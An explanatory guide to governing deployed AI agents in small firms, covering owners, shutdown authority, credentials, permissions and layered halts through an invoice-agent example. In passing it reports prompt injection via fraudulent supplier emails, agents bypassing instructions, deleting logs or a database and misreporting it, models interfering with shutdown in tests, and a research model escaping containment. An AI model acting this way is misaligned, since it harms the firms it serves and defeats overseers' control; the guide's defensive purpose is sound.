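# Practical controls for deployed AI agents: ownership, shutdown authority, credentials and permissions

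## What a deployed agent is and what there is to control

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. An agent can send an email, change a database record or set up a bank transfer itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to read. To take these actions, an agent needs some of the logins and access rights that an employee would have. An organisation that deploys agents therefore needs a named person who answers for each agent, someone with the authority and the means to stop it, logins that the organisation can replace or cancel, and access limited to what the task requires.

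Definitions of an agent vary a little. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, gives a more practical definition. It excludes chat windows that only answer questions, and it distinguishes agents, whose steps nobody has written down in advance, from older office automation, which repeats fixed steps against a stable interface.

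### The invoice agent and how it acts

An imaginary twelve-person firm that sells kitchen fittings uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads the invoice mailbox, enters each invoice as a bill in the accounts system, and prepares the payment in the firm's online bank, where a person releases it. Koch and Wellbrock rate extracting invoice data as a simple starting point and checking invoices against purchase orders as a moderately complex one. They list autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable starting points, which is a good reason for this agent to prepare payments but not release them.

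For a single invoice, the agent works through a cycle:

1. The agent receives an instruction. The office manager wrote a standing one during set-up ("enter every supplier invoice and prepare payment for its due date"), and a new email starts the run. The agent's software passes the model the instruction, the text of the email and a list of available tools.
2. The model chooses a tool call. It produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details to go with it: create a bill, this supplier, £1,840, due on the 30th. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet.
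3. A credential admits the call. The agent's software sends the request to the accounts system together with a secret token, and the accounts system checks the token.
4. The accounts system carries out the request and creates the bill, or refuses.
5. The result returns to the model as more text, perhaps a bill number or an error message, and the model chooses its next call.

One invoice can take many turns of this loop. Booth and colleagues note that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model several times before it finishes. Every effect the model has, including any on the ledger or the bank, passes through a credential and a system that somebody else built, and a firm can set limits at that point. The loop also lets in text from outsiders, because the supplier's email reaches the model alongside the office manager's instruction.

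### The vocabulary of access

Five terms describe what happens when the agent's request arrives at the accounts system.

*Identity* is the account or identifier under which the agent appears in a system. It might be a user called "invoice-agent" or the office manager's own login. A separate account is better, mainly because the firm can then tell the agent's entries from the manager's and cancel one account without the other. *Authentication* is the check that the caller holds the identity it claims. The *credential* is what the caller presents to pass that check. It can be a password, an API key (a long string that a program sends in place of a password), or a token issued under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one application limited access to another.

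The next step is *authorisation*, the decision whether this identity may do this particular thing. The accounts system checks the agent's *permissions*, which specify what the holder of the credential may do, to which data and in which environment. The invoice agent might have permission to read supplier records and create draft bills, but not to alter a supplier's bank details. At the bank it may prepare a payment but not release it. The release is an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person allows it.

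A thief who copies the agent's token can authenticate as the agent and do whatever the agent could do. The firm can respond by cancelling the token, but it cannot retroactively narrow the permissions the thief has already used, so it has to get those right beforehand.

### Small organisations and their use of agents

For these controls, a small organisation is a business, charity or professional practice with fewer than 50 people. That covers two of the size classes in a survey for the OECD by Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*: micro-enterprises with 1 to 9 employees and small businesses with 10 to 49. Medium-sized firms, with 50 to 249, often appear in the same statistics. Headcount is only a proxy. The problem changes because one person may look after the books, the computers and the passwords, and nobody has security as a job. Among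 the firms surveyed, 46% had minimal security measures or none, and only a small minority regularly reviewed who had access to what.

Nobody has a good figure for how many small organisations run agents. Estimates range from about one in a hundred to about one in three, mostly because of differences in who answered and what they counted.

The low estimate comes from the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which found that 16% of businesses of all sizes used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly 1% of all businesses. The survey covered 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, according to Technopolis Group, one of the two firms that did the research. The second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), drew on 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026, and Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly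 half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that AI use had doubled to 32%. The share using agents has presumably risen too.

Bianchini and colleagues found that 61% of their respondents used AI, but three-quarters of those users relied on simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. The two categories for firms with complex, tailored AI, including agents, accounted for 5% and 3.6%. The 2,018 responses are not a representative sample, because 1,376 came from Japan and the researchers reached firms through digital platforms that the firms already used.

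The high figures come from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. According to TechInformed's *SMBs test AI agents before ROI is proven, Upwork finds*, 34% of 195 leaders at US companies with 10 to 99 employees were piloting agents for workflow automation, and 62% were very or extremely confident about giving agents high-stakes tasks. Only 69% were as confident that their leadership team agreed on what an agent is, so some of those pilots may be chatbots. Surveys of AI use in general disagree almost as widely. TechInformed also cites US Census Bureau data from December 2025 to May 2026, in which 17% to 20% of businesses used AI at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) put the figure for small businesses at 66%.

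These numbers show at most that a minority of small firms run agents, many as trials, and that the minority is probably growing. Some owners may not know that their firm has an agent. Britain's official statistics agency, the ONS, found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff, and suggested that some employees use AI tools independently. If a bookkeeper connects an agent to the company mailbox during a free trial, a survey of businesses would probably miss it.

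### The joint guidance of May 2026

The confidence of Upwork's respondents conflicts with official advice. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the two agencies wrote with the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

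The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. A kitchen-fittings firm is only loosely part of that audience, and many of the recommended practices, such as cryptographic attestation and red-teaming several agents at once, assume the organisation has engineers. The guidance consists of non-binding recommendations, with a disclaimer that the material is general and is not legal advice. Binding duties come from laws and contracts.

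The guidance sorts the risks into five kinds, all of which apply to the invoice agent. *Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, so that anyone who misleads it or steals its credential gains that access. *Design and configuration* risks come from a poor set-up, such as an unvetted add-on or a system that checks permissions only at start-up. *Behaviour* risks include manipulation by outsiders and agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An invoice agent told to empty the mailbox by Friday might enter doubtful invoices. *Structural* risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread. *Accountability* risks arise when several components contribute to a wrong payment and each keeps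 only a partial log, which makes it hard to establish what went wrong and who is responsible.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to start with clearly defined tasks and expand in steps, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. They also suggest considering simpler alternatives, including dropping a low-value process altogether. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

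It is debatable whether the invoice agent passes that test. A draft bill is easy to delete, but the mailbox contains suppliers' bank details, and one careless click could send a prepared payment. On a strict reading, the firm should not use an agent for this task, but on a looser one, it can bring the task closer to low risk by giving the agent a mailbox that receives only invoices and having a person check payments before releasing them. Koch and Wellbrock take the looser view, since their core target for moderately complex work in smaller companies is tool-using agents with human approval.

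### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to tell it what not to do. The office manager can add "never change a supplier's bank details" to the standing instruction, and the model will usually comply. But the model receives that line as text alongside other text, some of which may come from a fraudster, such as "We have moved banks. Please update our details before paying the attached." Planting text so that a model will act on it as an instruction is called prompt injection. The agencies describe phishing emails with hidden prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

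The rule can also fail without an attacker. The agencies warn that agents may "bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives", and that identical prompts can produce different actions on different runs. A written instruction makes a bad action less likely but can't rule it out.

A permission works differently. If the agent's account lacks the right to edit bank details, the accounts system refuses the request however persuasive the email was, because the check runs in the system's own code and doesn't take the email's wording as an input. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation without such a limit gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" while it is there. The agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider does not belong to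 the privileged IT group.

Enforced limits have weaknesses too. A permission can block changes to bank details, but it can't detect a forged £1,840 invoice. For actions the permissions allow, the firm still depends on the instruction, the model and the person at the approval gate. Limits also hold only if the agent cannot lift them. An agent that runs under an administrator's account could grant itself the missing right, and the agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply this rule when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. A sensible approach is to use permissions to block whatever must never happen and to keep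 the written instructions for matters of judgement.

### Four questions

Permissions are one of four things that a firm can settle about an agent before it starts work. Each control answers a plain question.

| Question | Control | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent? | A named owner | The office manager |
| Who can stop it? | Shutdown authority, the standing right to halt the agent without first asking anyone | The office manager or the director, each acting alone |
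| What lets it in? | Credentials that the firm can replace or cancel | Separate credentials for the mailbox, the accounts system and the bank |
| What may it do? | Permissions cut to the task, and revised when the task changes | Read invoices, draft bills, prepare payments |

Some lists are longer, such as Koch and Wellbrock's fourteen-item "minimal" governance set for smaller companies, which includes a data classification, an audit trail and a process for managing changes to prompts and models. All four controls have a counterpart in their recommendations. Their paper is conceptual and includes no field trial, so it cannot show that a twelve-person firm would benefit more from fourteen items than from four.

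Another of the agencies' scenarios shows how the controls depend on one another. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off and the logs look normal, because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. Narrower permissions would have kept the attacker from approving payments. Cancelling the agent's credentials would have ended the intrusion, but only once someone with the authority to do so had noticed it, and the scenario includes no one responsible for reviewing the agent after deployment.

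## Naming an owner

The procurement agent in the agencies' scenario had nobody to review it after deployment. Such reviews are the job of an agent's owner, the named person who answers for its purpose, access, errors and retirement. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) lists seven questions for business leaders to ask before deploying an agent. The first is whether the agent has its own identity and a named person accountable for its behaviour. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for monitoring the agent, approving its actions or responding when it fails.

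Larger organisations have often left ownership vague. In a January 2026 survey, the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit body, asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% said security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. Most of those answers name a department, which doesn't help a colleague who needs to know whom to ring after hours.

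### What an owner does over an agent's life

Before the agent starts work, the owner decides whether the task justifies using one and writes down what the agent is for and what it must never do. Koch and Wellbrock recommend a period of "shadow mode", in which the agent handles real cases alongside the existing process but has no external effect. At the kitchen-fittings firm, the office manager would go on entering invoices by hand for a few weeks and compare the results with the agent's drafts.

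Once the agent is live, the owner keeps track of which systems it can reach, reads its alerts, checks a sample of its work and decides on any change to its instructions, tools or access. Koch and Wellbrock suggest watching how often people reject or correct the agent's output. A high rate points to a poor agent or unclear rules. A very low rate may mean that the agent is excellent or that people have stopped checking, and the owner can find out which only by checking a sample. They also advise measuring the time staff spend quietly fixing the agent's mistakes, since that time can cancel out the apparent saving.

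If the agent enters a bill twice, the owner finds out why, gets the ledger corrected and decides whether the agent should keep running. The owner also retires the agent when the task disappears or the software changes. In a second survey, with 418 responses, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% of firms had a formal process for retiring agents, and that many agents remain in place past their intended use with their permissions and credentials intact. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for that survey and helped write the questions.

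How much time this takes depends on the risk. *Sponsorship Lifecycle Workflows*, an unofficial open playbook for financial firms, sorts agents into three risk zones and calls for monthly activity reviews in the middle zone and weekly ones in the top zone. An agent that prepares payments probably warrants a weekly review, at least for its first few months.

### Business owner and technical owner

An agent needs a business owner who understands the work and a technical owner who understands the set-up. The business owner knows, for example, what a correct invoice looks like and whether the firm still needs the agent. The technical owner connects the agent to other systems and manages its settings and credentials. Koch and Wellbrock make the business owner accountable for choosing the task, redesigning the process around it and monitoring quality. They assign connections to IT, permissions to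 whoever handles security and training to HR, and they have management decide whether to expand.

Microsoft builds a similar split into Entra Agent ID, its service for giving agents their own accounts, but calls the business owner the *sponsor* and the technical owner the *owner*. Creating an agent identity requires a sponsor, while a technical owner is optional. The sponsor justifies the agent's access and decides whether to keep the agent, but can't change its credentials or settings. The sponsor can also disable the agent but can't re-enable it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A technical owner or an administrator has to do that. This asymmetry is sensible because disabling an agent by mistake causes a delay, while wrongly restarting one could do more damage.

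One person can hold both roles if they know the work, can operate the agent's settings and are not the only check on its riskiest actions. The office manager meets the first two conditions if the invoice agent is an off-the-shelf product with a settings page. The director should release the payments so that the office manager also meets the third. If the office manager both wrote the agent's instructions and released its payments, they could make the same mistake about a supplier in both tasks without anyone questioning it.

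### Finding the agents already running

A firm can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security funded, 82% of organisations had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The unknown agents most often turned up in internal scripts and automation (51%), AI platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), and ordinary business software with built-in automation (40%). SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 47% of organisations cannot reliably list all their agents.

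Small firms have fewer scripts, so the likelier culprits are plugins and software features. As the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* points out, an agent can arrive when somebody flips a switch in a product the company already uses. In a twelve-person firm, one person could probably do the search in an afternoon:

1. Ask everyone which tools act on their behalf, who set them up and what they connect to. People will answer more honestly if the director promises not to punish anyone.
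2. Open the administration page of the firm's email and office software and list the outside applications that have access to staff accounts.
3. Look through the users, integrations and API keys in the accounts system, the bank, the customer database and the website.
4. Check card statements and expense claims for AI subscriptions.
5. Check which AI features are switched on in software the firm already pays for.

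Each step can miss some agents. The bookkeeper's free trial won't appear on a card statement, and an agent that runs from a personal account may not appear on the administration page. The firm should repeat the search, perhaps every quarter, and switch off any agent it finds that nobody agrees to own.

### The register, the charter and the deputy

Each agent then gets one owner and one deputy. Microsoft also allows a group to act as sponsor, with every member holding the sponsor's rights. That provides cover for holidays, but each member can assume that someone else has read the alert. The financial playbook requires a backup only in its top risk zone. A small firm has reason to require one for every agent, since one person's illness could leave nobody in charge.

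The agent register can be a spreadsheet with one row per agent, giving its name, owner, deputy, the systems and accounts it uses and how to halt it. Behind each row sits a one-page charter. Koch and Wellbrock's version covers purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, owner, success measures and shutdown procedure. A deputy and a review date are useful additions. The invoice agent's charter might look like this:

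| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Enter supplier invoices as draft bills and prepare each payment for its due date |
| Owner | Office manager, for both the business and the technical side |
| Deputy | Director |
| Users | Office manager and director |
| Data sources | Invoice mailbox, supplier records in the accounts system |
| Allowed actions | Read invoices, create draft bills, prepare payments |
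| Forbidden actions | Release payments, change suppliers' bank details, change its own access |
| Success measures | Share of drafts that need correcting, minutes spent correcting them, late payments |
| Shutdown procedure | The office manager or the director halts the agent without asking the other, using the steps attached |
| Next review | In one month, or sooner if the task, the software or the staff change |

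The invoice agent in Koch and Wellbrock's example may not change master data, such as supplier records, or release payments above a threshold. The charter here forbids all payment releases, because a firm that pays a few dozen invoices a month gains little from letting the agent release the small ones. If the office manager can't fill in the charter's forbidden actions or shutdown procedure, the agent isn't ready to go live.

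### Handover when an owner leaves

These records most easily fail when an owner leaves. When a sponsor leaves, Entra passes the agent to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes this as a guarantee that someone is always accountable. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that unless the organisation has set up notifications, the agent keeps its permissions and the manager doesn't know that they are now responsible. The notifications can go to the manager and any co-sponsors. Agent ID is open to every Entra customer, but the governance features need a paid licence, according to Microsoft.

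A small firm can manage the handover manually by adding agents to the checklist it uses when an employee leaves. Before the employee's last day, the office manager goes through the agent's charter with the successor. The successor decides whether the firm still needs the agent and all of its access, then practises stopping it. The firm updates the register and replaces any credentials the departing employee knew.

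The handover is much harder if the agent signs in with the leaver's own login. Closing the account stops the agent, perhaps in the middle of a payment run, so the firm may be tempted to leave the account open. A person can own an agent without lending it their login, and Baylor University warns against agents that inherit everything their owner can see. Even so, 31% of organisations in the survey that Help Net Security reported let agents operate under a person's identity. Another 43% used shared or generic service accounts, and only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, with some organisations doing more than one of these.

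### A name in a spreadsheet or on the identity

Zohar Alon, chief executive of the identity company NewCore, argues against recording an agent's owner in a spreadsheet because it "goes stale the day the owner leaves" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*). He would record the owner on the agent's identity in the identity provider, the service that manages an organisation's accounts and logins. That service also issues and cancels the agent's credentials, so whoever looks up a misbehaving agent can find the owner's name and shut the agent down in the same place.

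Naming an owner works only if the agent has an identity of its own, since, as Alon says, "you can't put a name on a shared API key". Alon's rule is therefore "no owner, no credential". At the kitchen-fittings firm, whoever holds the administrator logins would ask for an owner's name before creating any key or account for an agent, and would refuse without one. If an owner left and nobody took over, the firm would cancel the agent's credentials. For keys that predate the rule, the firm could ask staff who owns them, set a deadline and cancel any that nobody had claimed. Staff can sometimes connect an outside application to their own mailbox without an administrator, so the firm would also need to restrict the setting that allows this.

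Microsoft Entra applies part of this rule by requiring a sponsor when an agent is created. But if a signed-in user creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra automatically enters that user, who may not have agreed to the role. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger link, using cryptography to tie an agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited time. The scheme is designed for open networks that lack a central registrar, a problem that a firm with one accounts system doesn't have.

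Alon's argument is weaker for a small firm than for a large one. The bank and the software company may issue the invoice agent's bank and accounts logins themselves, outside any identity provider. A spreadsheet can list both logins, and with two or three agents it takes a minute to update. The best arrangement is probably to keep the register as the full list and also write the owner's name in the description field of each agent account that has one.

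### The Gather survey

The main evidence that owners make a difference comes from the survey behind Zorz's article. Gather, a survey platform, questioned 214 leaders in November 2026, and NewCore published the results in December. Two in three could not shut off an agent in a single step. Companies where every agent had a named owner were nearly three times as likely as the rest to have a single-step off switch.

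Zorz reports the ratio without the two rates behind it, which makes the result hard to judge. If, for example, half of the companies had an owner for every agent, about 50% of those companies would have the switch, compared with about 17% of the rest. A different split would give different rates.

The direction of cause is also unknown, as Zorz acknowledges. Naming owners may lead companies to build off switches, because an owner soon asks how to stop the agent. Or companies may set up separate identities to get an off switch, and name owners because the setup includes an owner field. Both may also come from having a competent security team, in which case a small firm that adds an owner field without such a team may gain much less.

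NewCore has an obvious interest in finding that owners and off switches go together on the identity, because it sells a platform for managing the identities of staff and agents. The Next Web's *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents a corporate identity* describes it as a challenger to Microsoft and Okta, valued at $300 million. Zorz gives no company sizes, but NewCore (2026) headlined its announcement "Enterprise Confidence in AI Agent Control", so the respondents probably came mainly from large companies. At most of these companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most ran three or more sign-in methods at once. That would make it difficult to cut off an agent in one step, a problem that a firm with one agent and three logins may never have.

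The findings on unapproved agents are easier to accept. Most of the leaders said they were confident they could list every agent in their company, but six in ten of that group had found one in the past year that security had not approved or did not know about. The Token Security survey shows the same mismatch. Both sponsors profit from worry about hidden agents, but the respondents were reporting agents they had actually found. Some support for the findings on shutdown comes from outside the identity business. International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) covers research by the consultancy EY in which fewer than half of chief executives said their organisation could shut down an agent immediately.

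### Owners without power or time

A sceptic could still object that a named owner is mostly someone to blame. Suppose the charter names the office manager as owner, but the director chose the agent, the software company controls its settings, and nobody has set aside time to check it. If a false invoice gets through, the office manager will be blamed for something they could not have prevented.

Koch and Wellbrock warn against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. They say that anyone who reviews an agent's output needs time, training, criteria, access to the evidence and the authority to reject or correct the output. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless".

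The gap can open without anyone intending it. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that authority on paper drifts away from the authority people exercise and the authority software enforces, because different people maintain each version. Shariff cites a textbook rule under which a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. If nobody has entered that limit in the payment system, the treasurer can pay any amount without consent. Shariff also proposes a method for measuring such gaps, but nobody has yet tested it in an organisation.

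A small firm can check for the gap by having the director ask the office manager to pull up the agent's last twenty actions, pause the agent and reject one of its drafts. If the office manager has to ring someone for a password, the charter is wrong and the firm should fix the access before it relies on the named owner. The firm should also check that the owner has enough time. The financial playbook caps the number of agents per person at ten in its lowest risk zone, five in the middle zone and three in the highest. If the invoice agent saves six hours a week and checking it takes one, that hour should be counted in the office manager's working week.

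An owner's power also includes the right to refuse changes. If the director wants the agent to start chasing late-paying customers as well, the office manager should be able to say no, or to hand the director both the ownership and the risk. The objection is therefore right about owners whom firms name on a form and then forget, but it is much weaker when the owner can see the agent's work, stop it and turn down changes.

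### When the founder owns everything

In many small firms, the founder's name would appear on every row of the register. That may be accurate, but it leaves nobody to act when the founder is on a flight, and the founder ends up reviewing their own decisions. One person can also oversee only so many agents, and the playbook caps people at director level at three high-risk ones. It is better to assign each agent to the person who would otherwise do its task by hand, with the founder as deputy, because a bookkeeper, for example, will spot a strange invoice sooner than the founder will.

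A sole trader has no colleague to appoint as deputy, but an outside bookkeeper or accountant could take the role, given written instructions and the means to pause the agent. Otherwise, the trader can switch the agent off before going on holiday, which at worst leaves a fortnight of work to do manually.

### When an outside IT provider runs the agent

Other firms leave the whole set-up to a contractor. Microsoft's system lets a guest user from outside the organisation be either sponsor or technical owner. The technical role suits a provider, but the business role should stay inside the firm, because a contractor can't tell whether the firm really ordered £1,840 of hinges or still needs the agent. Koch and Wellbrock similarly argue that a firm that licenses a platform can't outsource its understanding of how its own invoices work.

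The provider should name a person for the register, since a helpdesk address has the same weakness as a department. The firm should keep a copy of the charter and its own administrator login so it can stop the agent if the provider doesn't answer. The contract should specify who reads the alerts and how quickly the provider must respond. It should also require the same steps when the contract ends as when an owner leaves: a walk-through for the successor and new credentials for every system the provider could reach.

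## Deciding who may halt an agent and making the halt work

The kitchen-fittings firm's charter lets either the office manager or the director halt the invoice agent without asking the other. Halting means stopping the agent, either for a while or for good. Before the agent goes live, the firm has to decide what should prompt a halt, who can act when the agent is running, and who may start it again. It also needs to check whether the "pause" button stops the current task or only prevents new ones from starting.

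### Who may halt

Two people with shutdown authority is a sensible minimum. A twelve-person firm could let anyone who works with the agent suspend it. Otherwise, a bookkeeper who spots a strange payment late on a Friday has to find the office manager while the agent keeps running.

Many people should be able to halt an agent because a needless halt often costs far less than a missed problem. If a needless halt costs the firm £50 in time spent typing invoices by hand, and a missed fraud costs £5,000, halting is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. Anyone who waits until they are fairly sure has therefore waited too long. These figures are invented, but many office agents have similarly lopsided costs. The calculation changes if stopping the agent does serious harm, as it might with one that answers a clinic's urgent calls.

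People also need to know what to look for. The consultancy Bain notes that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, and that a kill switch is useless without signals indicating when to use it. For the invoice agent, the signs might be:

- a prepared payment whose bank details differ from the supplier's record
- duplicate bills, or far more activity than on a normal day
- any attempt at a forbidden action, even one that the accounts system refused
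- a supplier asking about a message that nobody at the firm wrote
- a report from the agent that doesn't match the accounts system

One sign should be enough, and the person who sees it doesn't need to know the cause.

An agent can work overnight, when nobody is watching. The firm can either keep someone on call or restrict the agent to office hours. The restriction is usually better for a small firm, since work such as processing an invoice due in 30 days can wait until morning.

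The director should also promise in writing not to blame anyone for a halt made in good faith. If the director complains about a false alarm, the bookkeeper will probably ring for permission before the next halt. Needless halts are still worth recording, because several in a row may mean one of the signs is badly chosen.

### Who may restart

Fewer people should be able to restart an agent than to halt it. A suspicion is enough reason to halt it, but someone has to understand what went wrong before it can be restarted safely. A premature restart can also repeat the original harm while everyone believes the problem is fixed. Microsoft lets sponsors disable an agent but not re-enable it, which guards against this.

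At the kitchen-fittings firm, the office manager could restart the agent with the director's agreement. They would first write a few lines in the register on what happened, whether they have corrected the records, whether an outsider might have the agent's credentials, and what they have changed. If they can't find the cause, the agent should stay off or restart with fewer tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a restart of this kind. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

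OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for the most advanced models. An invoice agent doesn't need a safety case, but the firm can copy the limited return, for instance by giving the agent only invoices from ten familiar suppliers for the first week.

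### The layers of a halt

Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window is an unreliable way to halt it, because the model receives the message as more text. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests. The person halting the agent should therefore use administrator controls that the agent's own account can't change.

A full halt has five layers, each of which deals with something that the one before leaves running:

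1. **Stop new tasks and schedules.** The office manager turns off the timer or mailbox rule that starts the agent. The task already under way continues, and so may any tasks waiting in a queue.
2. **End running processes and sub-agents.** The office manager stops the current run, along with any further agents that it has created to handle parts of the task. Requests that have already reached the accounts system or the bank may still go through. The credentials also still work for anyone who has a copy.
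3. **Cancel access.** The firm revokes the agent's passwords, keys and tokens. Some systems go on accepting a token until it expires, and others keep relying on a permission check that they made earlier.
4. **Block the agent at the systems it acts on.** The firm disables the agent's user in the accounts system and at the bank, and tells the mail service to refuse its messages. This stops new requests even if they carry a valid token. It doesn't undo requests that those systems have already accepted, such as a payment scheduled for tomorrow.
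5. **Deal with half-finished work.** Someone cancels doubtful payments, removes duplicate bills and works out which invoices still need entering.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see when an agent creates sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that sub-agents may also have their own credentials. In that case, stopping the main agent and cancelling its token could leave a sub-agent running under a login that isn't in the register. A small firm can avoid much of this problem by choosing a product that doesn't create sub-agents, or by switching the feature off.

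How quickly a block takes effect depends on how often the system checks permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue for a check at every tool call rather than broad trust granted at the start. A block then takes effect at the agent's next request. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on stored permission decisions, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. Stored decisions could also defeat a halt, since the system might keep allowing access that the firm had withdrawn.

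The order should change if someone may have stolen a credential. The thief can keep using it after the firm stops the agent and its schedule, so the firm should cancel access and block the account first. It should also keep the agent's settings and logs, because deleting the agent may destroy the only record of what it did.

When the firm sorts out unfinished work, it should rely on the accounts system and the bank, and be suspicious of the agent's summary. Bain recommends checking the systems an agent touched, and cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database and wrongly told the developer that the deletion was irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning and rollback, so that an organisation can return to a known good state. At the invoice firm, that could mean saving the agent's last reliable settings and knowing how to reverse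 a batch of bills.

All of this has to fit on the page attached to the charter, along with the address of each settings screen and the bank's telephone number. Most companies in the survey Zorz reported had no single-step off switch. A firm with three logins can use a three-step shutdown, as long as the deputy can follow the steps without help.

### Registered, active, suspended and retired

The register should also show which of four states each agent is in:

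| State | What it means | Who can move the agent into it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | The agent has an owner and a charter but no live access | The owner |
| Active | The agent can carry out the tasks in its charter | The owner, with the director's agreement |
| Suspended | The agent can't act, but its settings and logs remain | Anyone with shutdown authority |
| Retired | The firm has removed the agent's access for good and kept the records it needs | The owner |

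A suspended agent can return to active status through the restart procedure. A retired agent should have to start again at registered status, with a new charter and new credentials, because the task and the people around it may have changed. Suspension also needs an end date, or an unwanted agent can sit for a year with accounts that someone could switch back on.

Marking an agent "suspended" in a spreadsheet doesn't halt it, so the entry has to match what the systems allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. With two or three agents, the office manager can do this by hand once a month. If the accounts system shows that an agent logged in after it was marked "suspended", the halt failed or somebody restarted the agent without permission.

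### How long a halt takes

The time to a full stop is a sum:

**time to notice + time to reach someone + time to act + time for remaining tokens to expire**

Suppose the firm has another agent, which emails customers about their orders, and it starts sending 20 wrong messages a minute. A colleague notices after 10 minutes and takes another 15 to reach someone with the authority to halt the agent, who needs 2 minutes to act. The agent sends 540 wrong emails in those 27 minutes.

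If the person only cancelled the agent's login, and the mail service accepts the existing token for another 60 minutes, the total rises to 87 minutes and 1,740 emails. Also ending the running process prevents the extra hour of emails, unless someone else has a copy of the token. Blocking the agent at the mail service prevents it even if someone does.

The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth most:

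| Arrangement | Minutes to a full stop | Wrong emails |
|---|---|---|
| Token works for 60 more minutes | 87 | 1,740 |
| Mail service blocks the agent at once | 27 | 540 |
| Same block, and the colleague who notices may halt the agent | 12 | 240 |
| Same block and authority, with a limit of 2 emails a minute | 12 | 24 |

Giving the colleague the right to halt the agent saves 300 emails and costs nothing. The rate limit helps even more because it reduces the damage in the minutes before anyone notices. Some harm happens too quickly for either measure to prevent. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted data in nine seconds.

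OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a report of 18 November 2026, gives a much shorter time of 35 seconds for a central halt of the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system, which connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail.

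The 35 seconds cover only the time to act, not the time to notice a problem or decide what to do, and stopping a model's output doesn't recall an email already sent. An OpenAI incident two months earlier shows how long the other steps can take. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If a working 35-second halt had immediately followed the alert, the run would have ended in about 16 minutes.

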